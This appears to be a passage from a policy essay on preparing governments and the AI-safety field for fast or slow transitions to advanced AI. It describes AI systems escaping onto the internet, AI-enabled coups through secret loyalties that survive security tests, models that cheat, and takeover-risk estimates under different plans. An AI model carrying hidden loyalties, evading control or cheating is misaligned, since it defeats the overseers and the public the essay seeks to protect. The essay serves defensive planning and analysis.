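Governments could reduce the problem by making part of the decision in advance. For example, a legislature could pass a law that takes effect for 90 days when an independent body certifies that a company has crossed a set threshold, unless legislators vote to stop it. If legislators were slow to act, the cautious option would then be the default, and the 90-day limit would limit abuse. The body would still have to make a difficult judgement, but on a narrower question than whether to regulate AI.

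The body would also have to stay independent. A reader of Bullock's essay points out that, after a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June 2026, the president can fire members of the US Federal Trade Commission at will. If the same applied to AI regulators, a president could stop them from acting or use them against a disfavoured company. Bullock acknowledges the libertarian fear that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them, and he cannot promise that none will.

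The objection barely weakens the case for gathering information and hiring experts, which are useful even if the government never restricts anything. It is a much stronger argument against postponing every substantive rule. A government that expects to have only a year should at least decide what would trigger its first rules and who would order them into effect.

### Expertise and emergency plans

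IFP wants Congress to let CAISI advise senior officials and AI companies directly, and to give it at least $84 million a year, about a quarter of RAND's highest estimate for a single secure data centre. IFP also wants the White House to give each agency a clear role in AI policy so that agencies can specialise. It wants intelligence agencies to collect and analyse more information on foreign AI development.

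Agencies need skilled staff as well as money. When Australia announced its regulator, the country's professional body for technology workers asked where the qualified investigators and testers would come from. An agency without them will have to rely on what the developer tells it, as the European players did. Training these people takes time, which is a reason to fund them before there is enough work to keep them all busy.

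An emergency plan would specify what counts as an emergency, who must be told and what they may do without further permission. Todd thinks companies and governments should agree on red lines, because people soon get used to capabilities that would have alarmed them a couple of years earlier. If a model crosses a red line, the response could range from notifying the government to shutting the model down.

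*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines three levels of severity that such a plan could use. A "deviation" causes some harm, but less than US agencies require before they treat an event as a national risk. In a "bounded" loss of control, the damage is great and containing the system is difficult but possible. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. The Medicare breach was a deviation. Governments would have to act at the bounded level or earlier, because nobody could reverse a strict loss of control.

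Some responses also need equipment that does not exist yet. If an AI system escaped onto the internet, nobody could currently find all the computers it was using or switch them off quickly. Todd notes that companies could design chips that allow this. Governments would then have to protect the off switch, since anyone who controlled it could shut down a rival's computers.

The players in the European exercises wanted to know in advance how exposed power grids, hospitals and other essential services were to AI-enabled attacks, because they could not decide what to protect first. They also found specific instructions for the most exposed organisations more useful than general warnings to the public. Governments can assess this exposure and prepare these instructions without forecasting when advanced AI will arrive.

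### Using AI inside government

Officials could complete some of the steps faster with AI. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to open OpenAI's email, but an AI system could have read it and alerted someone within seconds. Governments can also use AI to find flaws in their systems before attackers do. In October 2026, Australian agencies had to take several websites offline and patch them urgently because outside researchers had used AI to find vulnerabilities in a popular programming language.

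Todd thinks AI may be the only way to respond fast enough in an intelligence explosion, and recommends securing computing power and access to models beforehand. Governments would do best to buy from several companies, because an agency investigating a developer might otherwise have to use that developer's own model.

Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by automatically averaging people's incomes, which a royal commission found in 2023 did not comply with social security law. Yet a later review by the country's information regulator, described in IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*, rated no agency's transparency about automated decisions as "better practice". Four agencies had acknowledged using such systems, and outside evidence suggested that two more did. A faster system can apply an unlawful rule to more people before a court stops it, so agencies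 need to offer people a quick way to appeal and give someone the authority to suspend the system.

### AI that obeys the wrong person

Replacing officials with AI could also remove the check that comes from needing soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate. If an unlawful order has to pass through ten people who each independently have an 80% chance of obeying, it gets through about 11% of the time. Ten copies of one AI system in those jobs would probably all obey or all refuse. A system aligned to obey its owner would carry out a dictator's plans, which a misaligned system might ruin.

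*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways in which a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over an established democracy:

- A political or military leader could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader alone. The leader could then order the systems to ignore courts or an election result.
- The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its systems. Military robots might pass every security test and then turn on the government once the army relied on them. If AI systems did most AI research, they could also build the same loyalty into their successors.
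- A few people in a company or government could keep the most capable systems to themselves. With superhuman help in designing weapons, hacking, persuasion and planning, they could gain power gradually until nobody was able to stop them.

Nobody has staged a coup using advanced AI, so the evidence is mostly reasoning about systems that do not exist yet. A robot army would take years to build even if the software were ready. Exclusive access to the best models would be much easier to get, because companies already use their best models internally before anyone else can.

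Each route needs a different safeguard. Davidson and colleagues want developers to set and enforce rules against using AI for a coup, including rules that bind their own executives, and to let outsiders audit models for secret loyalties. Sharing the best systems with several groups would make it harder for any one group to gain exclusive access. Governments should buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers, so that one hidden loyalty cannot compromise all of it. Todd adds that middle powers such as the UK, Japan and Australia need enough expertise to check American models themselves.

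Davidson and colleagues also want AI systems in government and the armed forces to follow the law. A robot soldier that refused to fire on a peaceful crowd would restore part of the protection that human soldiers provide. Developers would have to build in this refusal before deployment and prevent any one person from removing it later. Otherwise, someone planning a coup could first have the system retrained to obey such orders.

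Requiring AI to follow the law is a less reliable protection against leaders who can change the law. Elected leaders have often weakened democracies through formally legal steps, such as filling the courts with allies. Some orders are also ambiguous, and somebody has to decide whether they are lawful. If the AI decides, it may wrongly block a legitimate government. If it refers every doubtful case to a judge, an emergency response could take too long. A rule against helping with obviously illegal acts, such as preventing a scheduled election, would therefore be easier to build and defend than a general power to judge whether the government's orders are lawful.

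Preventing AI-enabled coups and preventing misalignment can support each other. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* argues on the forum LessWrong that people attempting such a coup would make it easier for misaligned AI to seize power. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems with enormous power, and could not easily use other people to keep those systems under control. Rules that prevent anyone from giving AI so much authority would reduce both risks.

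### Physical defences

Biological defence is the most important example of work that officials cannot improvise. However quickly a government decides to hand out protective masks, it can only do so if it has already stockpiled them. IFP cites research in which current AI models designed working viral genomes and did much better than human virologists at troubleshooting complex laboratory procedures. These skills are useful for developing treatments, but they could also help someone build a weapon.

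Under Todd's plan, laboratories would regularly sequence all the genetic material in wastewater and look for anything growing exponentially, which could reveal even a new virus. Governments would stockpile better protective equipment so that essential workers could keep society running. Buildings would have ultraviolet lights that sterilise the air and filters that keep contaminated air out. These measures would slow the disease until vaccines arrived.

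An outbreak shrinks if each infected person infects fewer than one other person on average. If each would normally infect *R*₀ people, the defences have to prevent more than this share of infections:

1 − 1/*R*₀

Stopping the spread of a virus with an *R*₀ of 3 requires preventing two thirds of infections. Three independent measures that each prevent 35% of infections would together prevent about 73%, which is enough. They would not stop a virus with an *R*₀ of 6, which requires preventing 83%. Somebody designing a virus as a weapon could try to make it more transmissible for this reason, so defences that only just work against natural viruses may not be enough.

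Early warning makes every other measure easier. If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak three weeks sooner leaves 1/128 as many infections to deal with. The players in RAND's pandemic exercises ranked biological surveillance and early warning as their most important need. The scenario was a pandemic, so their ranking does not show that surveillance matters more than preparations for other dangers. The value of early warning also depends on having equipment ready when an outbreak is detected.

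Part of this plan could fail against some biological agents. Todd mentions mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. They might persist in the environment and kill people who came into contact with them. Stopping transmission between people would then not end the danger, and people might need filtered air and protective equipment for years.

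Most of these defences are worth having even if AI progress slows, because they also work against natural pandemics and laboratory accidents. IFP wants Congress, the White House science office and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to invest in them now. Wastewater monitoring should be among the first investments, since a laboratory needs a record of ordinary samples before it can recognise an unusual one.

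## How the ranking changes with the speed of the transition

Wastewater laboratories, secure data centres and tests for deceptive AI compete for the same money and sometimes the same skilled people. Which of them should get the next dollar depends on how long the transition lasts and how the preparations work together.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a good outcome requires that AI systems are aligned, that nobody steals or sabotages them, and that nobody uses them to gain unchecked power. Let the chances of these be 60%, 80% and 70%, independent of one another. The numbers are pure invention. The chance of a good outcome is then

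0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.336

or 33.6%. Ten more percentage points on alignment would add 5.6 points to the total. Ten more on checks on power would add 4.8, and ten more on security 4.2. Alignment comes first, but narrowly, and only because it starts out as the least likely of the three.

The gaps widen if one preparation can make up for another. Suppose aligned AI would repair half of the failures in checks on power, for instance by exposing a plot in time. A ten-point improvement in alignment would then add 6.8 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for the same improvement in security and 2.4 for checks on power. The table shows the gains, also in percentage points, under three more assumptions, each taken separately.

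| Assumption | Ten points on alignment | Ten points on security | Ten points on checks on power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation makes up for another | 5.6 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Aligned AI repairs half of the failures in checks on power | 6.8 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| Aligned AI repairs nine tenths of them | 7.8 | 5.8 | 0.5 |
| Aligned AI makes those failures half as likely again | 4.4 | 3.3 | 7.2 |
| Containment makes half of misaligned systems harmless | 2.8 | 5.6 | 6.4 |

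People who think solving alignment would take care of everything else are assuming a value of about nine tenths. If AI systems obey whoever owns them, including someone planning a coup, aligned AI could make checks on power more likely to fail, and work on those checks would matter most. Alignment ranks last if containment works well, because a misaligned system then does less damage. So alignment matters most only to the extent that aligned AI can replace the other preparations and nothing else can replace alignment.

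Letting AI do the repairs could also give it more control. The blog essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) cautions against plans that cede more control to a "good" AI, because a future in which AI controls humanity would be bad even if people were well off.

Governance that provides more time helps with every preparation, so it does not belong in any one column. If a slowdown added five points to each of the three chances, the total would rise by 7.8 points. If the preparations cannot substitute for one another, that is more than the total would rise from adding ten points to any one of them. But if a rival used the slowdown to steal the leading model, and the chance of good security fell by ten points instead of rising by five, the total would rise by only half a point.

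The table also leaves out cost. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten points cost $1 billion for alignment and $250 million for checks on power. If aligned AI repairs half of the failures, $100 million adds 0.68 points when spent on alignment and 0.96 when spent on checks. Checks now rank first, even though ten points on alignment are worth almost three times as much as ten points on checks. If aligned AI repairs nine tenths of the failures, alignment ranks first again, by 0.78 to 0.19. Further improvements also usually cost more, because people tend to find the cheap ones first. That is a reason to fund several kinds of work even when one is clearly ahead.

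### What each speed leaves time for

Speed affects these numbers mainly by determining which preparations people can still improve once the transition has begun. The table below compares a fast transition (six months), a medium one (three years) and a slow one (fifteen years), all assumed to begin two years from now.

| | Six months | Three years | Fifteen years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-month bills a legislature could finish, one after another | 0 | 4 | 20 |
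| US presidential elections | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 3 or 4 |
| Three-month rounds of finding and fixing a flaw in a model | 2 | 12 | 60 |
| Latest start for a three-year project that has to finish before the end | Six months ago | Two years from now | Fourteen years from now |

In the six-month case, people would have to rely almost entirely on what they had built beforehand. A government could use an emergency power it already had but could not create a new one. A company could use a working test for misalignment but would have little chance to replace a faulty one. A six-month pause would double the length of the transition, so it would be more valuable here than at any other speed, but officials would have only weeks to decide on it.

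In a three-year transition, institutions could pass a law and correct it, but only once or twice. Preparations that shorten delays, such as incident reporting and agreed thresholds, are probably most useful at this speed, because institutions could act in the months saved. In a six-month transition, the government might have no time to act on a report even if it arrived promptly.

A fifteen-year transition would give companies, courts and voters many chances to learn from failures. A six-month pause would lengthen the transition by only 3%. Because rivals would catch up many times over, keeping model weights secret would matter less, and defences that work against anyone's model would matter more. But agreements would have to last much longer, and checks on power could erode gradually, with no single event alarming enough to make people resist.

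People who follow AI closely disagree about which of these to expect, and they can change their minds quickly. Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would probably have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, he thought AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even a couple of months (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He now expects AI to equal the best experts in every field by 2030. In September, Naam argued that the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself (Naam, 2026, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*).

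In 2022, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued that takeoff speed strongly affects which safety work is worth doing. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now, so the people who already worry about it will do most of the alignment research. In a slow one, weaker systems show many of the same problems, and industry works on them for its own reasons. Those who worried early would do more good by looking for the parts of the problem that industry will miss. The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that the strategic implications are smaller than Shlegeris claimed.

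One reason to side with Wentworth is that the most dangerous faults may never appear in weak systems. Industry would miss those faults whether the transition was fast or slow, so the same research would be neglected. Events since 2022 support Shlegeris on the easier faults. Models cheated long before they were superhuman, and some companies have made cheating rare. But others still sell models that cheat often, so industry does not reliably fix even the problems it can see.

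### Two opposite lessons from a fast transition

If passing a bill takes nine months and the transition takes six, legislators cannot respond in time. Some people conclude that the outcome then depends entirely on whether the AI systems are aligned. Others conclude that political work has to come first, because nobody will be able to do it later, while alignment research can continue throughout the transition with AI's help.

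Suppose that during a six-month transition, AI systems do twenty years' worth of alignment research and the legislature completes no new laws. An extra year of human alignment research beforehand would then add only 5% to what the AI systems do. An extra year spent preparing emergency laws could determine whether any are in place. By this reasoning, the faster the transition, the more early effort should go to institutions.

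The reasoning fails if nobody can tell whether the AI systems' research is right. An extra year of human work on ways to catch their mistakes could determine whether the other twenty years are useful.

Early political work can stall because it needs the agreement of people who may not yet see the danger. Congress, for example, has had the AI whistleblower bill since May 2025 and has not passed it. Alignment researchers can start work without waiting for a vote. Someone who expects a fast transition and thinks legislators will not move before a crisis could therefore reasonably choose alignment, even if a law would do more good per dollar.

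Both sides also treat the transition's speed as fixed. If governments can slow it down, the first question is whether they will.

### Who provides the time

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who has worked with Shlegeris on these questions, sorts possible futures by how much support there is for safety. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes four plans and a fifth situation with hardly any plan at all:

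| Plan | Who supports safety work | What that support provides |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, through strong international cooperation | About ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government | One to three years of lead time |
| C | The leading AI company | The two to nine months by which it is ahead |
| D | A small team inside a company that offers little support | A limited amount of computing power |
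| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing, so the priority is to build political will |

Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. (Greenblatt's Plan A is separate from *AI 2040: Plan A*.)

The range implies that political will matters a great deal. Shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the risk of takeover by 0.68 percentage points. Suppose that Plan E had a 20% chance of happening, and that a technical discovery cut the risk under it by a tenth, from 75% to 67.5%. The discovery would lower the overall risk by 1.5 points. A political campaign would have to shift a little over two points of probability from Plan E to Plan A to do as much. Which of the two would be easier is a matter of judgement, as are the risk figures.

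Greenblatt nevertheless thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important. Plan A is much safer, but preparing for it is different from making it more likely. Even perfect preparation could remove only seven points of risk under Plan A, so if Plan A had a 5% chance, the overall risk would fall by at most 0.35 points. If Plan D had a 40% chance and better preparation took five points off its risk, the overall risk would fall by two points. These chances are invented, but the argument works whenever the safer plan is also much less likely.

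The kind of technical work also differs between plans. With ten years, researchers could try to understand in depth how models work. Under Plan C, the company aims to hand over quickly to AI systems, perhaps in a way Greenblatt calls "janky", so it needs to know whether those systems are trustworthy enough. Plan D leaves room for much less technical work.

*Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) considers roughly this last case. Ten people inside an AI company worry about misalignment, but the company is in a rush and mostly disregards their concerns. They can gather evidence of danger, install some safeguards and do alignment research. The company will reverse anything they propose unless it is cheap, uses little computing power and causes colleagues hardly any trouble.

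The other extreme is what *Ten people on the inside* calls the "safety case" regime, a standard so cautious that overall risk would be minimal if every developer met it. Shlegeris thinks competition makes it unlikely that developers will hold themselves to this standard. A safeguard that doubles the cost of running a model might be excellent under this regime but useless to the ten insiders, because their company would never use it. Researchers who expect a fast, competitive transition therefore have good reason to work on cheap safeguards, even if others would be more effective in theory.

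Greenblatt's table also shows why preparations are hard to rank by takeoff speed alone. Under Plan A, takeoff is slow because governments slow it down. Governance therefore partly determines the speed, which in turn determines how useful alignment research will be.

### If the effects take decades

The best-known case for expecting a slow transition is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. It argues for resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. Kapoor and Narayanan think drastic measures designed for superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. In their sense of the term, a normal technology can still be important. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan compares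 AI to electricity, but expects its effects to take decades because companies have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation before a new capability changes much.

Slow adoption does not protect against attackers, who can use a new capability without reorganising a company. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026). They propose strengthening whatever attackers might target. AI could test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders, and governments could pay people who find and report software flaws.

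Kapoor and Narayanan contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI from people who would misuse it. Inspectors could enforce nuclear treaties partly because weapons need enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such bottleneck in AI, and they think publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Restrictions could therefore delay the spread of dangerous AI by only months unless governments also controlled open-weight models and access to commercial ones. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could make all these controls ineffective, and the damage would be much greater if governments had not invested in resilience.

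Kapoor and Narayanan do not oppose every restriction. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who don't cause the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more extraordinary the measure, the better its justification should be. They regard export controls on chips as modest, and think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

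Their historical examples are good. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. For years, automated tools have also been better than people at finding certain software flaws. Anyone could download the tools, but they mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do.

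The evidence from late 2026 fits this view less well, because AI now finds flaws much faster than maintainers repair them. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that this is why they want more money for repairs, and they did warn that AI might upset the balance for a while. Their claim that AI has no physical bottleneck is also too strong, since training a leading model takes a huge number of advanced chips, which few factories can make. The claim is much more plausible for copying and running a model whose weights are already public.

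They explain that governments have neglected resilience because it requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to work together, which the US federal government does badly. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, because the president can do it alone. The problem is worse in a fast transition, since a government that can't coordinate resilience work in normal times is unlikely to learn how in six months. Someone could agree with every criticism of nonproliferation and still want a few months of restrictions while that work catches up.

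In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) also argues for resilience, treating it as a core part of a competitive national strategy for AI.

Stronger hospitals and code with fewer flaws do little against a system that escapes its developers' control and keeps improving. In a September 2026 note on Anthropic's figures for automated research, Narayanan addresses part of this problem, arguing that delegating tasks to AI is several steps away from faster progress and even further from recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion. Many software companies now use AI to write nearly all of their code, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. People remain responsible for work that is hard to specify as a task, and this bottleneck helps keep them in control.

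Two months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled and that AI was the main cause, which is evidence that delegation can lead to faster progress after all. Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity. The later steps towards an intelligence explosion remain unproven.

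Kapoor and Narayanan describe the median outcome they expect but do not assign probabilities to the alternatives. Planners need those probabilities, because someone who expects the transition to take decades but sees a 10% chance that it will take less than a year should still prepare for the fast transition if it is dangerous enough.

### Choosing without knowing the speed

Todd looks for work that people with very different views would consider helpful, or at least harmless. These views range from wanting an indefinite international pause to wanting the United States to race ahead of China. Of these options, Todd prefers those that are most neglected relative to the good they could do, especially in the most dangerous scenarios.

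Insisting on measures that nobody opposes gives up little when people are unsure how fast the transition will be, but a lot when they are confident it will be fast. Suppose a strict limit on AI research would add eight percentage points to the chance of a good outcome in a fast transition, but subtract four in a slow one by delaying useful technology. Better incident reporting would add three points either way. Someone who thinks a fast transition is 60% likely would value the strict limit at 3.2 points, barely more than incident reporting. At 90%, the limit would be worth 6.8 points, more than twice as much as incident reporting. Todd, however, doubts that anyone should be so confident about what helps.

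IFP asks instead what a policy would cost if the forecast behind it were wrong. Its five criteria for near-term policy are that a measure should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or have clear benefits, even if automated research and its dangers never arrive
- avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage
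- avoid creating a regulator that somebody could easily misuse

Hiring more staff for CAISI would easily meet the criteria. A halt that applied only to American companies would fail the fourth criterion, because the least careful developers would gain from it. An international halt might avoid that problem but would have trouble meeting the second and third criteria.

The two methods can lead to different recommendations. IFP recommends making it easier to build data centres and supply them with electricity, partly to preserve the American lead. People who want an indefinite pause would consider that harmful, so it would fail Todd's test. IFP also assumes that a longer American lead provides time and bargaining power, which people worried about a race might reject. Any set of criteria therefore still has to be combined with a judgement about which dangers are real.

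An older rule of thumb, common among people who worry about misalignment, favours work that helps a little if it partly succeeds, helps a lot if it fully succeeds, and is useful even if everything else goes badly. By this rule, alignment research, standards for companies and information security can all be worth working on at once, and people can choose among them partly based on their skills. The rule works best when preparations can replace one another. They can't in the opening calculation, where a good outcome needs all three, so adding ten points to the chance of success on alignment would be worth nothing if the chance of good security were zero.

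Some people who expect very different speeds of transition support limits on AI research that runs without people. Narayanan thinks the balance between people and AI could break if AI research became a closed loop with no people in it, and considers regulating that loop more important and more practical than limiting computing power or banning superintelligence. OpenAI has written that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement unless it can be done safely. *Iron Makes Iron* calls for laws worldwide to keep people in practical control of AI development, but warns that fear of self-improvement could lead governments to restrict the ordinary use of AI in research.

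A rule like this would burden companies very little in a slow transition, because they would still need people. It matters most in a fast one, where companies would be tempted to remove them. Lawmakers would have to define practical control, because a manager who spends ten seconds approving a week of an agent's work is still formally part of the process. The rule would therefore need a measure of how much the people involved understand, and nobody has a good one yet.

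### Where the people and money are

Neglect is hard to judge, because the available counts of people and money are rough. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 620 full-time equivalents at active technical organisations and 489 at non-technical ones. Adding up its entries by category gives a more detailed picture:

| Kind of work | Full-time equivalents, September 2025 |
|---|---|
| All technical safety work | 620 |
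| of which testing and evaluation | 100 |
| of which AI security | 21 |
| of which AI control | 11 |
| All non-technical work | 489 |
| of which governance | 223 |
| of which research | 161 |
| of which advocacy | 79 |

The list of AI safety organisations has no category for checks on power. It lists eight people at Forethought, which studies AI-enabled power grabs among other subjects. Such work may be very neglected, although the list would not include lawyers, journalists and civil servants who protect democracy in other ways.

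The security figure shows how misleading these counts can be. Suppose security and technical safety were equally important, and doubling the effort on either would solve the same share of the problem. With 21 people in security and roughly 600 in technical safety, an extra person would do almost 30 times as much good in security. But the 21 work at five specialist groups, and the count leaves out the AI companies' security teams. If those teams had 1,000 members, the extra person would do more good in technical safety. Critics of the analysis say it also misses many academics and counts people at broad institutes who spend only part of their time on advanced AI.

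All of these groups are small compared with the effort to build AI. Todd estimates that thousands of people work full-time on the measures he recommends, and more than 100,000 on bringing advanced AI sooner. He estimates that tens of people work on questions that would follow a successful transition, such as how to treat digital minds or govern space.

Funding is growing much faster than the workforce. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) uses public information to make best guesses of how much the main philanthropic funders give. The largest, Coefficient Giving, gave about $400 million in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy was on course to go from $60 million to $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to $250 million. The listed amounts total roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting because funders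 give money to one another. They exclude government budgets and companies' spending on their own safety work.

The number of people in technical safety has grown by about 21% a year. If the whole field grew at that rate in 2026 while philanthropic money tripled, the money available per person would rise from about $500,000 to well over $1 million. Extra money would then matter less, and extra skilled people would matter more. Grants also pay for computing power and other costs, so the figures per person don't measure salaries.

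The bulletin does not divide the money between alignment, governance, security and institutions. Dickens found that policy advocacy received far less than technical research, but the new money could have changed that. For scale, the Alignment Project led by UK AISI has £27 million for alignment research, £5.6 million of it from OpenAI. IFP proposes $84 million a year for CAISI, which would pay for 184 staff, while the 2025 count lists ten people there. Nobody knows how many points either programme would add to the chance of a good outcome, or can yet calculate the cost per point that decides the ranking.

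The Alignment Project's first round attracted over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and funded 60 of them. Either money for alignment research is still short or most of the proposals were weak.

How a funder should address a shortage of skilled people also depends on the expected speed of the transition. Suppose the transition begins in two years, just as a two-year training programme started now produces its first graduates. If the transition took six months, they would spend most of it learning their jobs, and the money would do more good helping experienced people move from related fields, such as computer security or public health. If it took fifteen years, even the programme's tenth class would graduate in time to be useful.
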